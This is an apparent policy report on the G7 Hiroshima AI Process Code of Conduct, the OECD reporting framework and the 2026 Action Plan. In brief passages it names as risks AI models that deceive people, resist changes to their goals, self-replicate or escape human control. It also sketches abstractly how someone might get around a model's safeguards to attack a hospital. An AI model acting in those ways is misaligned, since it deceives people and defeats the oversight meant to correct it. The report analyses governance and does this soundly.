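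Voluntary rules can also have indirect legal effects. Habuka and Socol de la Osa point out that companies can write such rules into contracts, and that courts can consider them when deciding whether a company was negligent. Legislators can copy them too. The Code contains no penalties, but it can still have an effect if others choose to use it in these ways.

The preamble to the G7's Code asks organisations to follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". In 2023 that was a sensible way to get something in place quickly. Three years later, companies that sell their most advanced models in the EU already have legal duties on testing and incidents that are more precise than the Code. The Code now matters most in countries without such laws, though it is also easiest for companies to ignore there.

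### Proposed additions

Habuka and Socol de la Osa support the Code but want the G7 to add to it. Their proposals include a shared vocabulary for AI governance, ways for people harmed by AI to obtain redress, and guidelines for governments' own use of AI.

The Hiroshima Code needs a vocabulary of defined terms. It uses the word "appropriate" more than 30 times in eight pages but never defines it, so two companies could follow the code in good faith and mean very different things by an appropriate safeguard. The EU code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk in question.

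The Code provides for people to report vulnerabilities, but not to complain about a harmful decision or seek compensation. Its only provision on government use is a reminder of states' duties under human rights law. This is a serious gap for a text that governments promote, because police forces and welfare agencies can use AI in harmful ways that no developer intended. Other agreements cover both subjects. The Council of Europe's convention, for instance, calls for remedies when AI violates people's rights, but it only helps people in countries that have joined it.

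In June 2025, CAIDP urged the G7 to prohibit AI that violates human rights and to require the termination of any system that escapes human control. The Code contains a general warning against systems that pose substantial risks to safety or human rights, but it does not name any prohibited uses or require developers to shut anything down.

Another criticism, made by the political scientist Cupać in *The Gender Code* (2025), is that neither the principles nor the Code mentions gender, whereas UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics devotes a whole policy area to it. She accepts that the G7's general approach to risk covers gender implicitly. The Code includes harmful bias among the risks to consider, so a conscientious developer would probably test for gender bias anyway, though developers could omit that test without contradicting the text.

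The G7 does not seem to have answered any of these proposals in public, and none has led to a change in the Code.

### Traces of the Code in EU law

The Code carries no penalties, but its list of risks has influenced the EU's AI Act. The Act contains a very similar list in an explanatory passage, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 110*. The passage attributes the list to "international approaches" without naming the Hiroshima Process, but the shared wording strongly suggests that the Code was the source. Both texts refer to "design acquisition" of weapons, apparently with a comma missing, and warn of a chain reaction that could affect "an entire domain activity". The EU's legislators also used other material, because the passage includes the risk of losing control of AI that does not follow human intentions, which is not on the Code's list.

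A recital helps people interpret a law but imposes no duties. Recital 110 has had a practical effect through the code of practice. The AI Act required that code's drafters to take international approaches into account, and they cited that requirement and Recital 110 when they chose four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The appendix that lists these risks does not name the Hiroshima Process either. Weapons and cyberattacks have close equivalents in the G7's 2023 code of conduct. The code of practice puts self-replication, a separate item in the G7 code, under loss of control, alongside dangers that the G7 had not listed, such as models that deceive people or resist changes to their goals.

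## The OECD framework under which companies report

The OECD publishes organisations' answers to the Reporting Framework, its questionnaire on the Code, but does not check whether they are true. On 30 November 2026, its public table contained 60 reports, 25 from the first round and 35 from 2026.

### How an organisation takes part

Organisations can report only if their country is a member of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or adheres to the OECD's AI Principles, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026). (HAIP is short for Hiroshima AI Process.) By their count in January 2026, these rules excluded companies from as many as 13 Friends Group countries, including Malaysia and Cambodia, whose ministers gave the keynote speeches in Tokyo two months later.

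An eligible organisation fills in a form online. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, it must answer every question and attest that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD estimates that this takes three to four hours, depending on how easily staff can gather the information, and tells organisations to leave out anything confidential. The form has seven sections, which follow the Code's 11 actions:

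1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and keeping systems secure
3. publishing information about AI systems
4. internal oversight and handling of incidents
5. labelling AI-generated content
6. research on safety and on risks to society
7. projects that benefit people more widely.

OECD staff then check that the organisation is in an eligible country, has answered all the questions and has provided working links. They can privately ask for more information, but they do not assess the substance of the answers.

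The OECD publishes each report in full on its AI website, OECD.AI. If the reporting organisation has also committed to the Code, the OECD lists its name and logo under the "HAIP Brand". The OECD states that this listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

Organisations must report again at least every 12 months. The OECD can remove an organisation from the brand listing if it misses that deadline, gives inaccurate information or acts in a way that contradicts its report. The last two grounds would be the most useful to the public, but nobody seems to be responsible for finding such cases, so the OECD would have to learn of them from journalists, researchers or former employees.

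### The pilot and the first round

The OECD drafted the questionnaire in 2024, during Italy's G7 presidency. It tested the draft with 20 organisations from ten countries between 9 July and 6 September, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The organisations included developers of advanced AI, start-ups, research institutes and firms that specialise in AI compliance and auditing.

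The framework opened on 7 February 2025, with a first deadline in mid-April. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* named 19 organisations that had reported by then, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. TELUS Digital, part of a Canadian telecoms group, followed in May. Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA and Infosys reported between October and December, bringing the first-round total to 25.

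Nine of the 25 were Japanese and seven were American. None came from Britain, France or Italy, even though Italy had led the G7 while the OECD designed the form. Bogen and colleagues also found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework had submitted a report. Because those organisations knew the framework well, low awareness cannot be the only reason so few companies took part.

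### The OECD's study of the first reports

Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025), in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD. They compared the organisations' self-reported answers under the form's seven headings and identified common practices, which they called "preliminary insights". The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* now describes the study as an analysis of all 25 first-round reports, but five of those arrived after the study was published in September 2025.

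The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* reports that large technology firms had the most advanced methods for evaluating risks and paid more attention to risks that affect society as a whole. It also reports that organisations with highly capable models had adopted capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer adds safeguards. Many used red-teaming, and used AI tools to help with testing.

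Companies that sell to consumers published documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses gave information mainly in contracts. Most organisations told users when AI was involved. Only some of the larger firms had tried watermarks or similar technical marks, which the Code recommends.

Some of the OECD's conclusions are stronger than this evidence supports. In its summary, the OECD reports that investment in AI safety is growing and that work on governance and incidents is expanding. A single round of reports cannot show growth, because there is no earlier round to compare it with. Companies may have written that they were investing more, but that is a weaker finding. The OECD (2025) also opened its press release by saying that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, although the study shows only that they reported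 taking such steps.

It is also hard to tell how much of this the Code caused. In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, a comment for the regulatory news service MLex, Hersey (2025) noted that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on their AI governance. Many of the practices in the reports would probably have existed without the Hiroshima Process.

Several participants said that writing the report had clarified who was responsible for what and had improved communication between technical staff, lawyers and executives. This modest finding seems the most credible, because participants had experienced the benefit directly and had little reason to invent it. The benefit is real, especially for a company whose AI policies are scattered across departments, but it does not depend on anyone outside the company reading the report.

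### What a reader can learn from one report

TELUS Digital's May 2025 report shows the limits of the first questionnaire. Bogen and colleagues found that the company had marked multiple sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. These answers show how the company sees its own role, and a customer worried about the data behind a model, for example, would know to ask another supplier.

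The reader cannot tell whether TELUS Digital is right. According to Bogen and colleagues, the OECD defined advanced AI systems very broadly for this purpose, as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Most software that uses machine learning fits that definition, and a technology company that deployed none would be unusual. TELUS Digital may have meant something narrower, closer to the Code's "most advanced AI systems". OECD staff check only that every question has an answer, so they had no reason to raise the matter.

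Reports from the leading model developers had a different weakness. Bogen and colleagues found that some relied heavily on the companies' own policy documents and were vague about how those policies work in practice. Others gave short answers and links. Linked pages can change or disappear, which makes it difficult to compare one year's report with the next.

Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 reports and found that most organisations did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones. Companies described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test results. Thirteen reports described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information on particular models, and one concentrated on models. The reports ran from nine to 60 pages. The paper's appendix lists Amazon's at 23 pages and ABEJA's at ten.

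The framework can provide an overview of how a company organises its work on AI risk. The University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026) gives the example of NTT, the Japanese telecoms group, which helped to design the framework. NTT has appointed joint chief AI officers to lead its management of AI risk, and it treats this as an area where companies should cooperate rather than compete. A business customer could use such details to find out who is accountable, but not whether the officers have ever delayed a product.

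The review by Bogen and colleagues is sympathetic to the framework overall. They also surveyed 110 people, recruited through their own networks and mailing lists, and interviewed some of the framework's designers and users. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all filed reports, donate to the Brookings Institution, the think tank that published the review. One of the reviewers had moved to Amazon's cloud business before it was published. If anything, these links make the criticisms more persuasive, because the reviewers had little incentive to exaggerate them.

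### What version 2.0 changed

In Tokyo in March 2026, the OECD announced a pilot of a revised questionnaire. Organisations from seven countries took part, and the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May, alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers (OECD, 2026). The table compares the original form, from the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, with the revised form, from its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*.

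| | First version, February 2025 | Version 2.0, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main questions | 39 | 31, many with several parts |
| Type of answer | Mostly free text | Mostly tick-boxes, followed by free text |
| Roles | Same questions for everyone | Each question marked for model developers, application developers, deployers or a combination |
| AI agents | Not mentioned | A separate question, plus items in several others |
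| Severe risks | "Unreasonable risks" mentioned as an example | A separate question on thresholds |

The questions differ only modestly by role. An application developer builds products on top of a model, and a deployer uses such products. The OECD recommends 21 of the 31 questions to all three groups. Only one, about the sources of training data, is for model developers alone. A deployer can skip nine questions, including those on copyright and on the security of test environments. A company now has to state its role at the start, which should still prevent some of the confusion in TELUS Digital's case.

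Tick-boxes make the form easier for small firms, which may not have a policy department to write long answers. A small company that rents a model from a large one can tick a box to say that its supplier handles much of the cybersecurity under their contract. Even so, the cybersecurity question alone has five parts, and many boxes lead to a request for a written explanation.

The framework includes new questions on agents, which are AI systems that can plan and carry out tasks with some independence, for example by using other software. Companies that develop or deploy agents must say whether they limit what an agent can do, let people approve or interrupt its actions, monitor it and keep logs. They can answer that they have none of these controls yet. Other questions cover the risks of several agents interacting, emergency measures such as withdrawing an agent's authority, and whether users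 are told when an agent buys something or sends a message for them.

The question on thresholds may be the most important addition, because the Code leaves "unreasonable" risk undefined. The OECD now asks each organisation how it decides when a severe risk would be unreasonable without mitigation. A company without formal thresholds can instead describe how it makes such decisions. The OECD does not set a standard, but a company that answers properly puts its own on record, and outsiders can later hold the company to it.

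Some of the new wording is softer. Version 2.0 drops the first form's two questions about support for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. A list of research topics that included bias, disinformation and fairness now has "information integrity" and "data quality and representativeness". Companies once had to describe research to minimise social and environmental "risks" from AI, which are now called "considerations". The OECD does not appear to have explained the changes. The reason may be the position of the United States, whose government rejected the UN goals in 2025, but that is a guess.

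Tick-boxes can also make a disputed claim look like a safeguard. On copyright, a company can tick a box to claim that its training is "a non-consumptive use of any underlying data", meaning roughly that the model analyses works instead of presenting them to readers. This is the AI companies' argument in a legal dispute with authors, and it doesn't describe anything the company does to protect rights holders' work.

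Several of the changes match what companies and reviewers had requested, particularly the structured answers and the division by role. But Bogen and colleagues also wanted companies to disclose whether anyone independent had audited parts of their report, who did it and what they found. Version 2.0 has no such question. It has spaces for naming the tools and metrics a company uses, but does not require the results.

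### Who pledged and who reported

The OECD announced at the launch that more than 50 organisations had pledged to report under version 2.0. By the end of November, only about 20 of them had a new report in the OECD's table.

Three first-round reporters, Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi, were not on the list of pledges published in May but have since reported. Google appears to have reported in both rounds, though it is unclear whether it had made a pledge.

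Excluding Google, the list included 15 first-round reporters, ten of which had reported again by the end of November. Only ten of the 40 newcomers had reported by then. Those still missing included the French developer Mistral AI, the consultancy Capgemini and the online retailer Zalando, as well as Amazon and SoftBank from the first round. Some may still report, since organisations can submit at any time. A company's lawyers also have to approve a public report, which is much harder to arrange than adding its name to a launch announcement.

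Of the 25 first-round reporters, 16 had filed again. The other nine had gone more than a year without filing, which is grounds for removal from the brand listing. Their old reports were still in the table.

Ten of the 35 reports from 2026 came from France, which had none in the first round. France chaired the G7 in 2026 and hosted the launch, so its government and industry groups probably recruited many of these companies. This suggests that governments can persuade companies to report, though most members of the Friends Group do not seem to have tried. India's Infosys is still the only company from the Global South to have reported. Meta did not report in either round, and neither did any developer from China, which is not an OECD member.

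The new reporters include the Paris transport operator RATP and several small consultancies. A transport company's report may be useful to its passengers, but it provides little evidence of how well the Code works for the most advanced models. For judging that, the return of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI matters more than the total number of reporters.

The OECD asked organisations that wanted to be part of its next analytical review to submit reports by 1 September 2026. It published 31 of them on 2 October. The full review does not seem to have appeared by early December, but the OECD has started a series of blog posts on the new reports. The first is *Inside AI risk management*. The second, *Governing agentic AI*, is about how organisations control their agents.

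### Risks without safeguards, safeguards without risks

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, makes a criticism that applies to both versions. It examined which AI risks large companies acknowledge in public. The sample was the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. The researchers collected 539 documents, including annual reports, AI policies and any Hiroshima reports they could find. A language model sorted the relevant passages into 24 types of risk, and people reviewed the result for every company.

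Of the 100 largest companies, 32 did not acknowledge any AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% did not, with a margin of error of about eight points either way. Companies that develop general-purpose AI acknowledged more risk than others, but unevenly. Of these companies, 85% mentioned discrimination and 15% mentioned misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals in conflict with human ones. That group had at most 15 companies and did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither was listed on a stock exchange when the researchers chose the sample. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the most prominent Hiroshima reporters.

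The study's exploratory analysis of safeguards is more relevant to the framework. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described at least one measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk it was meant to reduce. Unless a company names the risk, outsiders cannot judge whether the measure is adequate.

Saeri and colleagues argue that the Reporting Framework does not solve this problem. They describe the reports as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". They accept that version 2.0 is better, citing its structured questions, division by role and coverage of agents. But the OECD still does not require a company to say which risks it faces or which measure addresses each risk.

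The form supports the criticism. In the question on thresholds, companies can choose whether to give examples of situations in which their systems could pose an intolerable risk. Another question has a table for risk-management practices, which companies fill in by stage, from planning a system to operating it. A table with one row for each risk would have addressed this criticism.

In the previous chapter's worked example, an imaginary company's testers found that its model gave some useful help with making a pathogen. The company could complete version 2.0 without mentioning that finding. It could truthfully tick the boxes for outside red-teaming and capability thresholds, explain who approves a release and list its security controls. A reader would still not know that the testers had found a problem, or whether the company had added a filter, delayed the release or done nothing.

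A better form could be workable. Saeri and colleagues point to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, under which an organisation lists every control and justifies including or excluding it. They also answer the objection that such openness would help attackers. They say a company can acknowledge that its AI might be vulnerable to attack without describing its defences, and can give sensitive details to a regulator in confidence.

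Naming the risks would make the reports easier to verify, though they would still be companies' unverified descriptions of themselves. A researcher can test a claim that a particular filter stops a model from answering questions about pathogens, but can do little with the statement that a company conducts red-teaming.

### Disclosure first, requirements later

Supporters of the framework see voluntary reports as an early stage. Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, argued in 2025 that they give companies common reference points and help spread good practice. The OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework* calls voluntary mechanisms imperfect but "a good starting point". On this view, strict demands at the outset would have deterred companies from taking part, leaving governments with less to learn from when writing rules.

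Saeri and colleagues describe a similar path for climate reporting. Companies at first published emissions information in inconsistent formats, and researchers collected and compared it. In 2017 an international task force recommended a common format, which later became part of mandatory standards. Saeri and colleagues place AI reporting at the start of this path. They also cite a study that found listed companies in Britain cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors after the government required them to report those emissions.

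This is a good argument for a common format, but a weaker one for patience. The fall in emissions followed a legal requirement that Britain introduced in 2013, four years before the task force made its recommendations, so Britain did not need to wait for an agreed international format. Emissions are also easier to report than AI risks, because companies can count them in tonnes, while no comparable unit exists for the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon.

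Saeri and colleagues suggest requiring all large companies to report on a few common AI risks, and each company to add the risks that matter most for its industry and its role in AI. A bank that deploys AI, for example, would cover cyberattacks, fraud and the dangers of several AI systems interacting. The OECD already collects information on companies' roles, so it could include part of this in a later version of its framework without making reporting compulsory.

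Companies may resist making their reports comparable, because outsiders could then rank them even if the OECD did not. Participants in the first round strongly objected to any ranking, arguing that it would penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. They have a point, since a company that admits to a serious risk could look worse than one that leaves it out. But some companies would welcome comparison. The OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* presents the views of Salesforce, which has reported in both rounds. A company can gain a competitive advantage from transparency only if customers can see that its practices are better than its competitors'.

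## The Action Plan 2026 and its governance pledges

The Friends Group announced the eight-page Action Plan 2026 at the end of the Tokyo meeting. Three pages list the projects and the organisations that lead them, and in a five-page annex 20 of those organisations describe their contributions. A few projects would help companies use the Reporting Framework or help governments compare the Hiroshima texts with their own rules. Most of the projects are seminars, courses and web pages on AI more broadly.

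### A voluntary plan for one year

The plan is unsigned and has no legal force. It contains no budget, common targets or procedure for reporting progress. An organisation that abandons its project faces at most some embarrassment if others notice. The only next step the Friends Group set itself was to share the plan in later international discussions.

MIC described the projects as work for "the coming year", so the plan runs until about March 2027. A project unfinished in December 2026 was late only if its leader had set an earlier deadline.

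Half of the plan deals with AI governance, through workshops on the OECD's AI Principles and the Reporting Framework, seminars and websites on governance and transparency, and a study of interoperability. The other half deals with social deployment, through training for countries with little AI capacity and examples of AI in use.

MIC does not seem to have explained how it chose the projects. The annex suggests that organisations sent in their own descriptions and that MIC edited them lightly. Singapore's media and telecoms regulator, IMDA, wrote that it was "happy to co-lead with MIC", Adobe wrote "we propose", and Thailand's entry misspells the abbreviation of the British foreign ministry.

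Several projects were also under way before the Tokyo meeting. Thailand's workshop followed up one it had held in August 2025. In January, Southeast Asian and Japanese ministers had agreed to compare the Code of Conduct with Southeast Asia's AI guide. On 11 March, four days before the meeting opened, the Asian Productivity Organization (APO), an intergovernmental body based in Tokyo, signed an agreement on AI with the United Nations University, its partner for a summit in the plan. Listing these projects together is useful, but the plan deserves little credit for work that would have gone ahead without it.

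### Who leads the projects

The plan names 26 lead bodies, of which only four are governments.

| Type of body | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 4 | Japan (MIC), Singapore (IMDA), Thailand (foreign ministry), Egypt (communications ministry) |
| American companies | 7 | Adobe, Anthropic, Autodesk, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce |
| Japanese companies | 4 | Fujitsu, KDDI, NTT, Rakuten |
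| International organisations | 4 | APO, OECD, United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), World Bank |
| Non-profits and associations | 4 | Business Software Alliance (BSA), CAIDP, ISACA, SaferAI |
| Others | 3 | Japan's aid agency JICA, Fayston Preparatory School, expert centres of the Global Partnership on AI |

The plan formally belongs to the Friends Group, but only four of the group's 66 members lead any part of it. The other 22 lead bodies make up more than half of the Partners' Community, if all of them are partners, as the plan implies. Japan is the only G7 government with a lead role. Britain comes closest among the other G7 governments, as a co-host of Thailand's workshop.

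Companies are a sensible choice for some of this work because they know best how they test their models and write their reports. But their large role means that officials from countries with little experience of AI will learn about overseeing AI companies largely from those companies, which have products and policies to promote. Adobe's seminar is about a labelling technology that Adobe supports. BSA, a software industry trade association, described policy recommendations that include "workable AI governance frameworks". CAIDP and SaferAI can offer a more critical view, but they have far smaller budgets than Google or Microsoft.

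OpenAI has no role in the governance half of the plan; its only listed task is to share examples of AI in use. It has no entry in the annex, and neither do five other lead bodies: MIC, the OECD, the World Bank, Rakuten and Egypt's communications ministry. MIC, the OECD and the World Bank described some of their plans elsewhere. The plan only names Egypt, one of the four governments, under the heading for seminars and roundtables, so outsiders have no specific promise to check.

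### New and existing work in the annex

Six of the 20 annex entries describe new or expanded work and give a date or at least a year for it. SaferAI planned a workshop for the first half of 2026, and Adobe planned a seminar for the second half. The other four entries came from the APO, Fayston, JICA and the UNDP.

Eight entries describe new work without a date. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure IT systems, proposed a roundtable on training in AI governance. NTT pledged to share what it had learned from running one governance system across nearly 1,000 group companies. The others came from Singapore, Thailand, CAIDP, Fujitsu, Salesforce and the Global Partnership's expert centres. Two of the eight are borderline. Fujitsu offered to publish results "as appropriate", and Salesforce mostly described existing courses but said a new report and a resource hub were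 "launching soon".

The remaining six entries describe things the organisations had already done. Autodesk, which makes design software, wrote that it had published more than 40 "transparency cards" about the AI features in its products. The telecoms company KDDI pointed to its existing website on AI security. The entries from Anthropic, BSA, Google and Microsoft are similar. None of the six fits MIC's description of the plan as "specific voluntary actions to be undertaken".

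In the companies' defence, one of the plan's headings covers sharing information on websites, which they were already doing. A guide to good existing material would also help an official who doesn't know where to look, though only Autodesk and KDDI included links. Continuing an existing practice can also be useful. Anthropic, for example, wrote that it reports through the OECD's framework, and it did so again in 2026.

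### The Bangkok workshop on the OECD principles

Thailand's project was the first to produce a result. Its workshop took place on 30 and 31 March 2026, two weeks after the Tokyo meeting, at the Japanese ambassador's residence in Bangkok. It covered the AI Policy Toolkit, which the OECD was developing to help governments turn its AI Principles into national policy. The toolkit consists of a self-assessment for governments, an AI research assistant that searches policies from around the world, and fact sheets based on OECD analysis.

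Officials and experts from Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries tried out the toolkit and discussed AI safety, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Some also presented uses of AI in education and health care. The OECD (2026) wanted their feedback to check the toolkit's main features before its first release, scheduled for 2 June. The toolkit was already nearly complete, so the participants could probably change details but not the overall design. Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* reports that the OECD has since launched the toolkit and describes it as non-prescriptive.

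The Reporting Framework seems to have played a small part in the workshop. Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft, which both take part in the framework, spoke about their experience, but the Japanese foreign ministry did not mention training on completing the questionnaire. The plan allowed this because its heading refers to workshops on the principles "and/or" the framework. Training would also have been of limited use to Malaysia and Cambodia, whose companies had not been eligible to report in January.

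### Seminars on transparency and risk

Thirteen bodies lead the plan's seminars and roundtables, but only six describe a particular event in the annex: IMDA, Adobe, the APO, CAIDP, ISACA and SaferAI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and NTT describe publications, courses or know-how. MIC, Rakuten and Egypt's ministry have no annex entry.

IMDA offered a workshop with MIC on how companies can be more open about the performance and safety of chatbots. It also offered a session on the risks of AI agents, where participants could suggest real cases for Singapore's guidance on governing them. The session has an unusually clear use, because Singapore could add a good example from another country to guidance that companies consult.

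Adobe's seminar concerns action 7 of the Code, on helping people recognise AI-generated content. It covers Content Credentials, labels that travel with a file and record where it came from. The technical standard comes from the C2PA consortium, whose members include Microsoft and the camera makers Sony, Nikon and Canon. A label from a camera could help a photographer show that a picture is real, but a missing label proves much less, since people can remove labels.

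SaferAI's workshop is the governance project most relevant to the Code's main weakness, which is that it does not define an "unreasonable" risk. The workshop covers risk modelling for large-scale harm from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes risk modelling as building scenarios that trace how a hazard could lead to harm, then estimating how likely and severe each path is. Most of the paper's writers work at SaferAI.

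Suppose a model can find flaws in software. A criminal might use it to shut down a hospital by getting around the model's safeguards, finding a flaw in the hospital's systems, breaking in, and disabling equipment before anyone responds. If each of the four steps had a one in ten chance of success once the previous step had succeeded, an attempt would have a one in 10,000 chance of success. With 1,000 independent attempts a year, the chance of at least one success would be nearly 10%.

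If the chance of getting around the safeguards were one in 100, the yearly risk would fall to about 1%. These figures are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain, but a company that makes such estimates has to state its assumptions, which outsiders can then dispute one by one. It could also use the estimates to answer the Reporting Framework's question on thresholds. SaferAI acknowledged in its annex entry that AI risk modelling still has open questions, and it planned to work on them with academics and governance researchers.

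### How a mapping between two rulebooks works

MIC, IMDA and Fayston lead the third governance project, a study of interoperability. The study uses mappings, also called crosswalks, which are tables showing which provisions of one rulebook correspond to provisions of another. A company that has gathered evidence for one set of rules can use such a table to see where that evidence would help with the other.

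To make a mapping, officials divide one text into provisions. For each provision, they look for passages on the same subject in the other text. They then compare who must do what and under what conditions, and record a match, a partial match or a gap.

An existing crosswalk connects the AI risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency, with AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework from Singapore. Its first row matches a NIST provision on having policies and processes for managing AI risk with 17 numbered AI Verify items under nine headings, including security, fairness and human oversight (NIST, 2023). A company that has completed those checks has a good start on the NIST provision, but the crosswalk does not prove that the company has satisfied it.

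A careful mapping also records differences that a company would miss if it relied only on matching headings. Japan's AI Safety Institute compared the NIST framework with Japan's AI guidelines for business. According to DataGuidance, a legal information service, both recommend monitoring systems after release, but the Japanese guidelines also suggest incentives for reporting problems.

#### The Code and the ASEAN guide

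Japan and Singapore chose to map the Code to a guide on generative AI that ASEAN published in January 2025. An ASEAN working group chaired by IMDA wrote the guide, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*, and is also responsible for the mapping.

The ministers had committed to this work on 15 January 2026 in the *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (2026). That commitment also covered Japan's guidelines for business and ASEAN's 2024 guide to AI governance, but the Action Plan includes only the comparison between the Code and the newer guide.

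The provisions on AI-generated content show what one row might look like. This pairing is an illustration, and officials may arrange theirs differently.

| | Code of Conduct, action 7 | ASEAN guide, section 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Developers of the most advanced AI systems | ASEAN as a regional body |
| What they should do | Develop and use ways for people to recognise AI-generated content | Encourage governments, companies and researchers to share good practice, and collect real examples |
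| Techniques | Watermarks and similar methods | Watermarks and cryptographic records of a file's origin |
| Qualification | Where technically feasible | Technical methods can fail, so policies and enforcement should support them |

Action 7 and section 3.7 cover the same subject and techniques, but they are meant for different people and set different tasks. A developer that watermarks its images is following action 7, but it cannot use the watermark to show compliance with section 3.7, which has no recommendations for developers. ASEAN (2025) wrote its recommendations for policymakers at the regional level and did not include any for national governments.

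The same difficulty affects other pairs. Action 2 of the Code is about developers finding and fixing problems after release. The guide's section on incidents recommends that ASEAN develop a common understanding of what an incident is and how organisations should report one. Unlike the Code, it also suggests that reporting requirements should depend on how serious the incident is.

This mapping would therefore save companies less work than the one between NIST's framework and AI Verify, but it could be more useful to governments. An official in Cambodia or Viet Nam who wanted national guidance on incidents could take the developer's tasks from the Code and the definitions and reporting levels from the ASEAN work. The two texts cover mostly the same topics, including testing, security, data and safety research. The guide also recommends that ASEAN align its future work on shared responsibility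 with the Code where relevant.

The most important gap is probably in the treatment of severe risks. The Code's main list of risks includes help with weapons, cyberattacks and self-replicating models. ASEAN put weapons, effective cyberattacks and loss of control in a short section for "future consideration", and said there was broad consensus that AI at the time could not escape human control. That judgement is nearly two years old. A mapping that records the gap plainly would give ASEAN a reason to update the guide.

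Neither Japan nor ASEAN appears to have published the mapping by early December 2026. Technical difficulty is unlikely to explain the delay, because Singapore has already mapped AI Verify to the Code, one of the two texts, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. Agreement may take longer, because ASEAN normally works by consensus. Its digital ministers launched the guide in January 2025 and adopted the statement with Japan in January 2026, so their next yearly meeting would be a natural time to publish the mapping.

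#### Fayston's smaller study

Fayston, the South Korean school, planned to compare the Reporting Framework with school governance and accreditation systems. It had already completed the OECD questionnaire, and CAIDP lists it among the first wave of reporters. Its paper is meant to identify where the two overlap, where gaps remain and how a school could put the framework into practice.

The study will matter little for frontier AI. It could still show whether a questionnaire that the OECD designed mainly for AI developers makes sense to an organisation that only uses AI. A school may be more candid about this than a large technology company.

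### Delivery by December 2026

The table shows where the main governance projects stood in early December.

| Project | Due date in the plan | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand's second workshop | None | Took place on 30 and 31 March |
| SaferAI's workshop on risk modelling | End of June | No evidence that it took place |
| CAIDP's resource page | None | Online by June |
| CAIDP's webinar | None | Absent from CAIDP's page in June |
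| APO's summit | October or November | No evidence that it took place |
| Adobe's seminar | End of December | Unconfirmed, but not overdue |
| Fayston's working paper | End of 2026 | Unconfirmed, but not overdue |
| Mapping of the Code to the ASEAN guide | None | No evidence of publication |

SaferAI may have held its workshop in private, as researchers often do to discuss dangerous capabilities. If so, the rest of the Friends Group would have learned little from it unless SaferAI circulated the results. SaferAI did advertise an online talk about its work on measuring risk, SaferAI and BlueDot Impact's *Inside SaferAI*, but that was an introduction for a general audience, separate from the workshop in the plan.

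CAIDP's page makes a modest contribution by bringing together the G7's texts, a timeline from 2023, the membership figures and links to the companies' reports, which are otherwise spread across several governments' websites and the OECD's. CAIDP also included its criticisms of voluntary commitments, so a reader who arrives through the Action Plan will find an argument for binding law. The page needs regular updates to stay useful. In June it still showed the number of reporting organisations as of 4 May, before version 2.0 of the questionnaire opened.

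The APO has delivered part of its promised programme of podcasts, three panel discussions at the University of Tokyo, internships and a summit with the United Nations University. On 30 July it held its second public symposium, on AI safety, talent and international cooperation, according to the Asian Productivity Organization's *APO GAIA Advances International Cooperation on AI Readiness, Safety, and Talent Development* (2026). If these symposiums are the promised panel discussions, one was still to come. The internships were starting with Indonesia as a pilot.

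The podcasts have become less frequent than planned. The Asian Productivity Organization (APO) wrote "bi-weekly" in the annex, presumably meaning every two weeks, but its *APO Genuine AI Action (GAIA)* describes monthly episodes. The summit also looks less certain than in March. At the end of July the APO still called it "proposed", and its project website gave the date only as "late 2026". It may have moved to December or to the following year.

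Much of MIC's follow-up seems to fall to one official, Yukio Teramura, who heads its Hiroshima AI Process Secretariat. He attended the Bangkok workshop in March. On 16 April he visited the APO's head to discuss their joint work, according to the Asian Productivity Organization's *APO Secretariat and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications Collaborate* (2026). In July he spoke at the APO's briefing for embassies. His involvement shows that MIC kept working on the plan after the meeting. But the plan does not require his office to publish a list of finished and unfinished projects, and without one, other members have to check more than 20 organisations' websites to find out what happened.

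## Training and support for countries with little AI capacity

The deployment half of the Action Plan offers lower-income members examples of how others use AI, courses for their officials, and programmes for their students and young researchers. As of December 2026, the largest programme in operation was a free online course from the University of Tokyo, which about 25,000 students started in April. The World Bank's AI Academy, the main new project from the Tokyo meeting, does not appear to have held a course yet.

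### Shared examples and student programmes

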